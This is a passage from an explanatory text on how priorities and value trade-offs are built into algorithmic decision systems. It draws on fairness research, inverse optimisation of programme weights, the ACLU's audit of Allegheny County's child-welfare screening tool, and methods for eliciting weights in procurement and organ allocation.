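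Some choices lie deeper in the software, including how developers search for a compromise between accuracy and fairness. *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (Champion, 2025) examines two methods. Developers can set the priorities first and have the computer find the best model for them, or they can have it map many efficient compromises before they choose one. Champion argues that both methods reliably find efficient compromises. In tests that predicted people's salaries, the mapping method found better compromises in some regions of the trade-off when the aim was to reduce a gender gap, and the priorities-first method did so when the aim was to reduce a racial gap.

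Developers who want an efficient compromise therefore need other reasons to choose between the methods. Setting priorities first takes less computing if one answer is enough. Mapping gives finer control over the compromise and adapts more easily to new data. These reasons are practical, and Champion doesn't try to classify them as scientific or social, so the article is weaker support for Johnson's view than the Ambien case. But the choice of method affects what the organisation sees, which can be a finished model with the priorities already inside it or, with mapping, a range of models from which somebody has to choose.

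### The case that algorithms expose priorities

If no system can be free of values, neutrality must mean something else. Rudner proposed that objectivity should include being precise about the value judgements in an inquiry and those that might have been made instead. Software may meet that standard more easily than people do.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make this case for decisions such as hiring and university admissions. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to find out why a manager chose somebody else. The manager may lie, or may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision, because people often construct their reasons afterwards.

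A predictive model leaves more to examine. A training program takes a target variable, possible predictors and data on past cases, and produces a second program that scores new applicants. The training program can't run until somebody specifies a target. A police department that wants "good officers", for example, has to choose between officers who make many arrests and officers who get on well with the community, or decide how much each quality counts. An investigator can then ask why the department chose that target, train another model on a different one and compare the results. Kleinberg and colleagues show that any discrimination in the scores comes from the choice of target, the choice of predictors or the training procedure, including its data, and that an investigator can calculate how much each contributed.

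Software can also measure the trade-off between two goals. Suppose a university wants both high grades and racial diversity among its students. It can use a model to predict every applicant's grades, rank Black and White applicants separately, and calculate the average predicted grade for each possible mix. Plotting these averages gives a curve that shows how much the average would fall, if at all, for each increase in diversity. An admissions officer who weighs the same goals by intuition can't produce such a curve. The university still has to choose a point on the curve, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

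They also show that a choice that looks neutral, such as withholding gender or race from a model, can be the worse one. Imagine that managers rate salesmen sensibly but give every saleswoman the lowest mark. A model without data on gender has to treat all ratings alike, so it underestimates the women, whereas a model with that data can learn that women's ratings don't predict their future sales. In data on American teenagers, a model with access to race would have let a university admit substantially more Black students at the same average grade than a model without it. Whether the law allows a model to use such data is a separate question.

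Refusing to use software isn't neutral either. In an earlier study of New York, some of the same researchers estimated that better risk predictions would in principle allow courts to jail 42 per cent fewer people before trial with no increase in crime.

All this depends on conditions that many organisations don't meet:

- **Records.** The organisation has to keep the target, the predictors and the training data. Systems that learn continuously from web searches or online advertising may not keep them.
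- **Access.** Investigators must be able to run the model on cases of their own, since nobody can work out what it will do just by reading the code.
- **Rules.** Somebody has to require the records and the access. Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret, and public agencies often depend on those vendors.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The cases in earlier chapters support both the promise and the warning. Researchers with the hospital software's data could see what it was doing, while those studying American tax audits had to work around a confidential selection method.

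The contrast with people is somewhat overstated. Kleinberg and colleagues write that experimenting with behaviour is impossible with humans, yet they cite a well-known experiment in which employers were less likely to call back applicants with typically African-American names. But researchers can't show the same manager the same application a thousand times with one detail changed and have the manager forget the earlier versions.

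The argument is also weaker for language models. A company can run one as often as it likes, but it can't look up a target variable for choosing suppliers, because nobody specified one. Even when a target is visible, the reason for choosing it may not be. Anyone at CarCorp, the firm that sold car-loan leads, could have seen that a good lead meant a credit score above 500, but they couldn't have learned from the model that the staff chose that number because of missing records.

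### What makes a score look neutral

In a 2018 Pew survey that Johnson cites, 40 per cent of people thought algorithms could make decisions free of human bias, while 58 per cent thought programs would always reflect human bias. Several features of an ordinary recommendation encourage the first view.

A single score looks neutral because it resembles a measurement. In one of the tenders described earlier, supplier 2 beat supplier 3 by 82.5 points to 82.4. Those scores combine a forecast, a scoring formula and a set of weights, and a reader can't tell which of them produced the gap.

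Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, use a famous result in statistics to show how a total can conceal what happens to its parts. Suppose somebody takes one reading of each of three unrelated quantities, each with random error of variance one. The natural estimate of each quantity is its own reading. James and Stein proved in 1961 that other estimates have a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. In the simplest version, one multiplies every reading by

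1 − 1/(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)

For readings of 1, 2 and 2, each reading is multiplied by 8/9, so the first estimate is 0.89. If the third reading had been 4, the first estimate would have been 0.95, even though the two quantities are unrelated. The total error is smaller on average, but the error in a single estimate can be larger. If the quantities were the delays of three unconnected suppliers, a supplier could fairly object to a rating that depended on the others' results.

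Kloumann and Tygert conclude that no single number can represent everyone's values, and that organisations should rely more on prohibitions, though they accept that one number may be enough for a simple task such as controlling a robot vacuum cleaner. Their conclusion is more convincing as a warning against relying only on a single number than as a reason never to calculate one, because a buyer with three bids still has to choose between them.

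The person who chose the objective is also usually absent when somebody reads the result. A buyer can ask a colleague who recommends the fastest supplier why speed matters so much, but a ranked list may depend on weights that a consultant entered years earlier.

Labels add to the effect when they name the goal instead of the proxy. "Quality score" sounds like a finding about quality, whereas "estimated chance of a credit score above 500" leads readers to ask what credit scores have to do with quality. A doctor who saw "predicted spending next year" instead of "health risk" would have been more likely to notice the problem with the hospital software.

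Leaving a default in place doesn't look like a choice. An employee who changes a threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 will probably have to explain why, while one who leaves it at 0.5 won't, although both settings involve a judgement about errors. Scientists treat defaults the same way. A 5 per cent significance level, for example, means accepting a one in twenty chance of finding an effect where none exists. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook as saying that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, and that they became established in practice without a rigid theoretical justification.

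### Reactions to discrimination by software

Experiments suggest that people often judge software more leniently than a person who does the same thing. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, with participants from the United States, Britain and Norway. In the first, 240 Americans read about either a personnel specialist or an algorithm that rated applicants' CVs from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The story was based on a real program that Amazon developed and then scrapped.

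Across the studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attribute this to participants being less inclined to think that an algorithm had acted out of prejudice. A company also gained less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did.

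Among more than 150 Norwegian technology workers, even those who reported knowing more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm. But people were more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created it. This fits the idea that software looks neutral partly because people don't see who made it.

*Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) offers a different explanation. It found that people expect an algorithm to ignore individual characteristics and apply the same rules to everyone, so they see less bias in an unequal result when an algorithm produced it. Members of stigmatised groups did too. This perception made participants more likely to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes. If people believe an algorithm treats everyone alike and women still score lower,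 they may conclude that the women were worse candidates.

The evidence is mixed. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, in which people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. This was a conference poster, but Bigman also led the eight earlier studies, so a disagreement between rival teams can't explain the difference. Reactions may depend on how researchers describe the algorithm or on what participants have recently read about AI.

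*People see more of their biases in algorithms* also supports the view that algorithms can expose bias. Morewedge, Çeliktutan and Cadario trained algorithms on participants' own decisions. Participants saw more bias in the algorithms' decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were identical and the researchers rewarded honest answers. They saw as much bias in the algorithms' decisions as in other people's. In Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, Morewedge said that bias is hard to prove in a single hiring decision but can become visible when an algorithm combines many of them. A manager might therefore recognise a preference in a model that they would deny having themselves.

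Explaining where an algorithm's preferences come from may not change people's minds. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) reports an experiment on hiring with 716 participants, in which telling people that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on their views.

### Objective, but not preferred

People can regard software as objective and still not want it to make decisions. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025 for *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026). Each participant considered one of four kinds of decision and rated how acceptable it would be for an employee or an automated system to assess the risk involved. The table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

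| Decision | Employee | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage terms | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

The preference for an employee was large for hiring and mortgages, small for prison sentences and not statistically significant for insurance. Participants saw automated systems as objective, and one wrote that such a system "is not racist". But they valued an employee's ability to consider circumstances missing from the data, such as a young borrower's short credit history. Another participant objected that a system could discriminate "while hiding behind 'neutral' algorithms".

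These results are compatible with those of Bigman and colleagues, who asked how people react after discrimination has happened. Bosri and colleagues asked whom people would want to make the decision. An organisation could therefore face resistance when it introduces a system but hear fewer complaints when the system treats people unfairly.

Some participants also chose between goals that an automated system couldn't fully achieve together. Between 68 and 80 per cent, depending on the decision, put correct results ahead of equal treatment. The wording may have encouraged this, because the survey described bias as favouring people with brown hair, which sounds milder than racial discrimination. Opinions were more divided when equal treatment conflicted with privacy, here meaning protection against an employee finding out whose sensitive data had helped train the system. Equal treatment came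 first for 76 per cent in hiring and 63 per cent in sentencing, while privacy came first for 60 per cent in mortgages and 54 per cent in insurance. A vendor that ranked these two goals the same way in all four products would go against the majority in two of them.

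## Can unstated priorities be worked out from a system's behaviour?

An investigator can collect a system's recommendations and the options it did not recommend, then work backwards to the priorities that would explain them. This method can be used even though a vendor may keep its formula secret, and a model trained on past decisions may have no formula that anyone can read. Researchers did this in the experiments on AI shopping assistants described in an earlier chapter, using choices they had set up. Most organisations have only their ordinary records, which are harder to interpret.

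### From choices back to weights

Inverse optimisation starts with the options and the choice made, and finds the objective function under which that choice would have been the best. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews uses of the method, including estimating people's preferences between travel routes and the aims behind medical treatments.

Suppose a company's purchasing software compares offers on price p and delivery time q, and picks the offer with the lowest p + vq. Here v is the value of a week, which nobody at the company knows. If the software picked an offer with price p* and delivery time q*, then for every rejected offer

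p* + vq* ≤ p + vq

The values of v that satisfy all these inequalities are the exchange rates that fit the choices. The table shows four invented orders.

| Order | Chosen offer | Rejected offer | Value of a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €52,000, 6 weeks | €50,000, 8 weeks | At least €1,000 |
| 2 | €30,000, 9 weeks | €36,000, 7 weeks | At most €3,000 |
| 3 | €84,500, 7 weeks | €80,000, 10 weeks | At least €1,500 |
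| 4 | €40,000, 12 weeks | €43,200, 8 weeks | At most €800 |

In the first order, the company paid €2,000 more to get the part two weeks sooner, so v is at least €1,000. After three orders, v must lie between €1,500 and €3,000. This is consistent with a purchasing manager's belief that a week is worth €2,000, but not with a belief that it is worth €4,000, because in the second order the software turned down a chance to save two weeks for €6,000.

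The fourth order doesn't fit with the others. The software accepted a delay of four weeks to save €3,200, so v would have to be at most €800, but the other three orders together require at least €1,500. Chan and colleagues explain that one can then look for the value that fits the choices best, but this requires a measure of fit. One measure is the number of orders explained, and any value from €1,500 to €3,000 explains three of the four. Another measure adds up how many euros worse each chosen offer was than the best one available. That total is smallest at €1,000 a week, where it is €2,300, although this value explains only two of the orders. The answer therefore depends on which measure the investigator chooses.

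It may be better to ask why the fourth order is different. The part may have been for stock, so time mattered less, or the rejected supplier may have had a poor record, which the formula p + vq leaves out. Or the department may have had a spending limit of €42,000, in which case the software could never have chosen the faster offer. The fourth order would then be no evidence of the value of a week, and the range from the first three would still hold.

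### What a cash-transfer programme valued

When an organisation ranks people instead of offers, a high position can mean two things. The person may stand to gain more than others, or the organisation may give that person's gain more weight. Suppose a programme ranks a poor household above a richer one. With gains g and weights w, this implies

w(poor) × g(poor) ≥ w(richer) × g(richer)

If both households would gain equally, the poor household's weight is at least as high as the richer one's. But if the poor household would gain three times as much, its weight could be as low as a third of the other's.

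*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) examines PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. The paper distinguishes between households' gains and the weights the programme placed on them. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as income, occupation and housing.

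The researchers first estimated how much each type of household would gain. The programme had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. Comparing the two groups showed how the money affected consumption per person, young children's sick days and older children's missed school days. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16 per cent, reduced sick days slightly and had little effect on missed school. Indigenous households had larger gains in consumption than others.

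The second step was to find the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households. The model sets the value of including household i at

wᵢ(b₁Δ₁ᵢ + b₂Δ₂ᵢ + b₃Δ₃ᵢ + a)

where Δ₁ᵢ, Δ₂ᵢ and Δ₃ᵢ are the estimated effects on the three outcomes, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the weights on those outcomes, a is the value of giving the household money regardless of any effect, and wᵢ is the weight on the household itself. A computer then searches for the values that make the observed ranking most probable.

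The table gives the weight on a household relative to an otherwise identical one, calculated from the published coefficients. Only the weights in the last column take the programme's effects into account.

| Characteristic | Ignoring effects | Allowing for effects |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Head of household finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 |

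Indigenous households ranked higher, but by less than their larger gains would justify, so the implied weight on them was below one. Someone who looked only at the ranking would conclude that the programme favoured them.

That last result is less certain than it looks in the table. The main model measures consumption on a logarithmic scale, so a 10 per cent gain counts equally for every household. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead, the weight on indigenous households was above one, though still much lower than the ranking alone would imply. The same happened when they used only the list of eligible households. The safer conclusion is that the ranking greatly exaggerates any preference for indigenous households.

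The weights on outcomes are also easy to misread. About 55 per cent of the programme's implied value came from handing over the money, 45 per cent from higher consumption, and less than 1 per cent from health and schooling, even though policy documents had stressed both. But families decide how to spend the money, so the model measures only how far the programme's valuation of an outcome differs from the family's own. A weight near zero on sick days could mean that officials valued children's health exactly as much as parents did.

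The government changed the score in 2003, and the implied weight on indigenous households rose to 1.06, close to the 1.07 that the researchers obtained by asking Mexican residents in 2023 which households should have priority.

These results depend on several assumptions. The researchers had to extrapolate the programme's effects for the 14 per cent of households that weren't eligible. They assumed that the programme either didn't affect the outcomes they didn't measure or placed no value on them. They also assumed that some details of family composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, change how much a household gains but not how much weight the programme gives that household. Without such characteristics, household weights alone could explain the ranking, with every outcome weighted at zero.

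A company could apply the same method to a list of customers who get a discount, provided it had also run an experiment like those in the chapter on target variables.

### Tests for people who can run the system

An investigator with access to the system can create test cases instead of searching old records for informative ones. The simplest test is to change one input and see whether the ranking changes. In the earlier tender with three bids and a relative linear formula, cutting supplier 2's delivery time by a week adds one point to its score, and raising its price by €120 removes that point. An auditor who had never seen the formula could find the €120 figure by trial and error.

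This test can also separate criteria that always occur together in the records. If the fastest supplier was also the most reliable in every past order, nobody can tell from the orders which quality the software rewarded. The auditor can find out by entering an imaginary supplier that is fast but unreliable. However, changing one input at a time can miss criteria that matter only in combination.

When an organisation knows its weights but isn't sure they are right, it can vary all of them within a plausible range and count how often the top choice changes. In the first chapter's example, firm B wins if a week is worth between €2,000 and €3,000. If the manufacturer considers every value from €1,500 to €3,500 equally plausible, firm B wins half the time and firms A and C each win a quarter of the time. With more criteria, a computer can draw thousands of random sets of weights and count the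 winners in the same way.

The result depends on the range of values tested. If the manufacturer tries only values from €2,200 to €2,800, firm B always wins and looks like a safe choice. The test also can't reveal a criterion that everybody forgot to include.

A more thorough test is to rebuild the model using other design choices that a reasonable developer could have made. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) adapts a method from psychology called multiverse analysis, which makes a developer's implicit decisions explicit and examines how they affect a model's fairness. If a developer listed six decisions, such as how to treat missing data, with three defensible options for each, trying every combination would mean building 3⁶ = 729 models. In a case study on predicting public health coverage, the paper found that the same model could get very different fairness scores depending on how the researchers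 evaluated it. A dishonest developer could therefore try several evaluations and publish the most flattering one.

### The Allegheny family screening tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a predictive model since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of suspected child neglect to investigate. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". But the model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Removal is an official decision, so it can miss children who are harmed and include others who are not.

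The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, obtained the model's weights and a close copy of its training data, with about 800 variables. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) used these to examine several design choices, including the threshold for selecting variables, which the developers had described as "rather arbitrary".

The researchers first looked at the effect of a single input by comparing people whose data were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a history in the county's behavioural health database. Scores were 0 to 3 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 20, when the alleged perpetrator had such a history. The database covers public services, so parents who pay for private treatment probably don't appear in it.

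The researchers then rebuilt the model without certain groups of variables. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a child who was later removed scores higher than one who wasn't. The AUC was 0.739 for the original model, 0.737 without data on juvenile probation, and 0.737 without variables that record whether somebody had ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits. Removing the behavioural health data also made little difference.

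The choice of variables did affect which families the model flagged. Without the juvenile probation data, the share of families with a probation record that the tool labelled high risk would have fallen by more than 10 per cent. Among reports involving five or more people, the original model recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others. Removing the "ever" variables narrowed this gap from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. If two models are almost equally accurate but flag different families, the county has to choose between them mainly on grounds other than accuracy.

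A small change in accuracy doesn't prove that a variable was irrelevant, though, because other variables may carry the same information. Removing the behavioural health data, for example, may still leave benefit records that are related to disability, so the rebuilt model could still give disabled parents higher scores.

The way the software combines children's scores had a larger effect. The model scores each child, but staff see one result for the household, based largely on the highest score. The ACLU gives a hypothetical example in which a report concerns a child who scores 5 and whose siblings score 10 and 18. Under the county's rules, the whole family counts as high risk. These rules labelled 33 per cent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 per cent of others, and differences in the number of children didn't explain the gap. Using the highest score is defensible because county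 staff have to assess every child on a report, but it is a decision about how cautious to be, and the accuracy figures for individual children don't measure its effect.

### The county's reply

The ACLU asked the county for comment twice, in January and February 2023, and had received none when it published the paper. In January, Fortune (2023) reported that the county said it used data related to disability because they help to predict removals, and that it knew of no concerns about these variables from past evaluations or community feedback. ABC17 News reported that a county spokesman did not answer detailed questions about the ACLU's findings after they became public.

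Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, responded to the criticism in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, saying that every child welfare risk tool the developers knew of considered parents' mental health and substance use, and that the score was "advisory only".

The county's 2024 summary defends the tool more broadly, without mentioning the ACLU's paper. It cites a study in which the gap between investigation rates for Black and White children in the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool was introduced. Two of that study's three authors had helped to develop the tool. A separate evaluation, which the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, estimated that the overall gap in investigations fell by 32 per cent. The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening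 Tool* (2024) does not mark this reduction as statistically significant, although it does mark a larger one in the share of families who had a case opened.

The county and the ACLU could both be right, because they make different comparisons. The county compares decisions made with the tool to those made before it existed, while the ACLU compares the tool to other versions the county could have built. A tool can improve on unaided staff and still contain choices that make it harsher on some families for almost no gain in accuracy.

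### Constraints, mistakes and intentions

The ACLU could rebuild the model because it had the weights and the data. Investigators who have only past decisions may not be able to identify the objective, because different objectives can produce the same choices, as with the sixteen aims of online platforms in an earlier chapter. Even a perfectly consistent set of orders shows only how much a company will pay to save time, not why. It may pay €2,000 to save a week because its production line would otherwise stop, or because the manager dislikes complaints.

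An inferred weight can also reflect a characteristic that the investigator left out. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy analysed without including race. The policy may appear to favour people with a certain level of income, because income is correlated with race. They therefore recommend including characteristics that might be a source of bias, as well as those the organisation thinks should count.

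Mistakes cause a similar problem. If a buyer chose a supplier that promised delivery in 6 weeks and took 12, an investigator who uses the actual delivery time will conclude that the buyer cared little about speed. The investigator needs to know what the buyer expected. Likewise, officials who overestimated how much one group would gain from a programme may have ranked that group highly without giving it extra weight.

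An inferred weight does not show that anyone intended it. The researchers estimated PROGRESA's weights from a score that statisticians had designed to identify poor households, not to account for how much each household would gain from the money. An official could truthfully say they had never decided that an indigenous household's gain should count for 0.84 times as much as a non-indigenous household's. The estimate would still be useful, because the official could check the assumptions behind it and then decide whether to change the score.

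## How can an organisation choose its trade-offs openly and keep them under review?

An organisation that has found out the most its software would recommend spending to save a week still has to decide how much a week should be worth. Often a committee lists the criteria and gives each one a percentage weight. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, identified twelve frequent mistakes in such decisions, including setting the weights before knowing how far the options differ.

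### Weights without a range

Lehtonen and Virtanen (2022), in *Choosing the most economically advantageous tender using a multi-criteria decision analysis approach*, use the example of choosing a car to explain the mistake. "Price is four times as important as top speed" has no clear meaning until somebody states the ranges of price and speed. Suppose the cars cost between €15,000 and €20,000 and have top speeds between 150 and 200 km/h. The statement then means that the whole €5,000 range matters four times as much as the whole 50 km/h range. That makes 50 km/h worth €1,250, or €25 for each extra km/h. If the price range were €15,000 to €35,000 instead, the same statement would make each extra km/h worth €100.

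The assumed range can also decide a tender. In the earlier example, supplier 1 offered a part in 18 weeks for €4,200, supplier 2 in 15 weeks for €4,500 and supplier 3 in 13 weeks for €4,750. Suppose the buyer gives price 40 per cent and delivery 60 per cent, and scores each criterion from its worst value to its best. The full range in delivery time is then worth one and a half times the €550 range in price, or €825. If the delivery range is the five weeks between these bids, a week is worth €165 and supplier 3 wins. If the buyer had set it at 10 to 20 weeks, a week would be worth €82.50 and supplier 1 would win.

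A criterion should therefore get more weight when the options differ more on it. People don't seem to make this adjustment without help. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments that compared three ways of asking for weights. When participants rated the importance of each criterion directly, their weights did not change with how much the options differed on it. A committee might well give delivery time a weight of 60 per cent whether the offers are two weeks apart or twenty.

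### Swing weights and pairwise comparisons

Swing weighting makes people consider the range of each criterion before they set weights. The buyer imagines an offer with the worst value on every criterion, here €4,750 and 18 weeks, and chooses which one to improve to its best value. That improvement gets 100 points, and the buyer scores the others against it. Suppose the buyer would rather cut the delivery time to 13 weeks, and gives 80 points to cutting the price to €4,200. Five weeks are then worth 100/80 of €550, which is €687.50, or €137.50 a week, and supplier 3 wins.

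The points are still hard to justify. Few people could explain why a saving of €550 deserves 80 points rather than 90, yet at 90 points a week would be worth about €122 and supplier 2 would win. The weights also apply only to the range the buyer had in mind.

Even with well-chosen weights, every week saved counts the same unless the buyer also says how the benefit is spread. Lehtonen and Virtanen use bisection, asking the buyer which delivery time splits the benefit in half. Suppose cutting delivery from 18 weeks to 13 is worth €650. If each week is worth an equal €130, supplier 3 wins. But if the buyer puts the halfway point at 16 weeks, the first two weeks saved are worth €325 in total, and so are the last three. Going from supplier 2's 15 weeks to supplier 3's 13 is then worth only about €217, which is less than the €250 it costs, so supplier 2 wins.

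Lehtonen and Virtanen tried both steps with purchasing staff on a real Finnish Defence Forces tender after it had ended. They concluded that the resulting model captured the staff's preferences more reliably than the usual scoring formulas. This was only one case, and they were testing a method they favoured. The extra work is probably manageable, though. They cite an estimate that an average public tender in Europe takes 123 person-days, with bidders bearing three quarters of the cost.

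In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1977, people compare criteria in pairs and say how much more important one is than the other. Software then calculates the weights that best fit their answers. With n criteria this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 3 for three criteria and 45 for ten. The answers can contradict each other. For example, someone who rates price twice as important as delivery, and delivery three times as important as service, should rate price six times as important as service, but may not.

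Each comparison is easy to understand, but the standard question leaves out the range, so using the method repeats the mistake about the car. Lehtonen and Virtanen add that the method's weights typically differ from those of swing weighting, and that it is prone to rank reversal. An organisation could fix the missing range by stating it in each question, but this would not prevent rank reversal.

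### Putting a price on a week

Pricing out asks for the exchange rate directly. The buyer takes one offer, say 18 weeks for €4,200, and names the price at which 17 weeks would be exactly as good. If the answer is €4,310, a week is worth €110. The buyer can then compare all the bids as if they had the same delivery time, by adding the value of the extra weeks to each price:

C = p + v(q − 13)

Here p is the price, q is the delivery time in weeks, v is the value of a week, and 13 is the shortest delivery time offered. The organisation chooses the offer with the lowest C.

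| Value of a week | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | €4,600 | €4,660 | €4,750 | Supplier 1 |
| €110 | €4,750 | €4,720 | €4,750 | Supplier 2 |
| €150 | €4,950 | €4,800 | €4,750 | Supplier 3 |

As the chapter on scoring formulas showed, the winner changes at €100 and at €125 a week.

Managers can debate this number more easily than a 60 per cent weight. A production manager may know what it costs to hire a replacement machine for a week, and a finance manager may point out that there is a spare part in the warehouse. They don't need to agree on a figure. If one says €140 and the other says €300, they would both choose supplier 3.

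A figure of €110 looks far more exact than anybody's judgement about a week, so it is better to give a range. If the managers can only say "between €90 and €140", any of the three suppliers could be the right one, and the managers know which question they still have to settle. With a 60 per cent weight they would be just as unsure, but the software would still pick one supplier, and they might never notice their uncertainty.

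Pricing out has other weaknesses. It is a form of trade-off weighting, in which people look for two imaginary offers that they like equally. Lehtonen and Virtanen consider this slower and more mentally demanding than swing weighting. The price people name may also depend on whose money it is, since a department with an unspent budget in December might name a higher price than in January. For goods that people refuse to price, such as a safe workplace, a constraint may be better.

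The value of a week can also depend on another criterion. An early delivery date is worth less from a supplier that often misses its dates, so the buyer can't simply add up separate scores for speed and reliability. Lehtonen and Virtanen mention merging the two criteria into one as a solution, which here could be the date by which the part will almost certainly have arrived.

### Twenty-six people and the heart waiting list

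The US national organ transplant network now ranks lung patients by a weighted score and is considering the same for hearts. To help set the weights, it uses a pairwise comparison exercise that is open to anyone. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) quotes the network's description of the exercise, in which participants see pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which is more important. The description gives no distances, so one participant may imagine 50 miles and another 1,000.

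Zilberstein and colleagues raise a different objection, that rules about which patient goes first are only a means, and people should instead say what they want the whole system to achieve. They therefore asked participants to choose between two sets of national results. In one example, option B offered 0.7 more years of life per donated heart than option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could also answer "too close to call".

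The method assumes that each person values a set of results x by a weighted sum, w·x, where w is that person's set of weights. If someone prefers x to y, w·(x − y) must be positive, so the answer rules out all weights that make it zero or negative. The software chooses each new question to narrow down the remaining weights. It needed about 40 questions per person on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The researchers then asked everyone ten more questions, and the estimated weights correctly predicted 76 per cent of the answers.

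They averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to perform as well as possible under those averaged weights. They tested the policy in a simulation that used data on real donors and patients from April to December 2019.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current rules | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
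| Patients who get a heart within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Biologically hard-to-match patients who get a heart | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Patients from disadvantaged communities who get a heart | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Average distance a heart travels | 0.04 | 610 miles | 731 miles |

The weights apply to outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, so they mean that the full range in years of life matters about nine times as much as the full range in miles, not that one year matters nine times as much as one mile.

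Scored with the participants' average weights, the current rules achieved 66 per cent of the best score possible with perfect foresight, and the new policy achieved 95 per cent. Most of this improvement didn't depend on asking anybody about trade-offs, since a simple rule that gave each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain reached 92 per cent. The participants' weights made more difference to particular groups than to the overall score. Under the simple rule, 56.2 per cent of hard-to-match patients got a heart, a smaller share than under the current rules, while the new policy raised their share slightly.

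These results come from a simulation, and no hospital has changed how it allocates hearts because of them. The gain in years of life is a statistical estimate. Hearts also travelled further under the new policy, which matters because they stay usable for less than four hours.

The participants were 26 people from academic communities, 14 of whom had doctorates. The published demographics don't show whether any of them had ever waited for a heart transplant. Another 22 people quit after about eight questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues removed them, so anyone who found the questions too upsetting or tedious to finish had no influence on the weights.

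The participants disagreed a good deal. The average weight on hard-to-match patients was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about these patients a great deal and most very little. The average is a compromise that may match hardly anyone's view. The researchers chose it because it maximises the group's total satisfaction as measured by their model, but they mention that an organisation could use a rule based on fairness instead.

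### How a food charity shared out the votes

An earlier project, published in 2019, involved people with first-hand knowledge of the system. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, often whichever was convenient, and a fifth of the recipients received 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI*, by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, describes the year they spent with the charity building an algorithm to recommend recipients. The algorithm had to balance the recipients' needs against how far volunteers would have to drive.

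The 23 participants were three of the charity's staff, eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Each first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, and a computer used the answers to estimate their weights. Those who continued also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to factors such as travel time and the local poverty rate, and then compared these rules with the estimated weights. On 50 new questions, the estimated weights predicted 83 per cent of a participant's answers on average, and the participants' own rules predicted 78 per cent. Ten of the fifteen people who completed every stage chose the estimated weights over their own rules.

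Comparing recipients and writing rules sometimes produced different priorities from the same person. One member of staff thought about daily operations when comparing recipients and gave travel time a lot of weight, but favoured poorer areas when writing rules. She chose the priorities from her comparisons because they were closer to how the work is done, although her rules appealed to her as an ideal. Another participant trusted only the rules he had written, even though the estimated weights predicted his answers better. An organisation that asks in only one way may therefore mistake an effect of the method for a firm priority. Asking in both ways takes longer, but it gives people a chance to notice and resolve the conflict. One volunteer realised that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't count.

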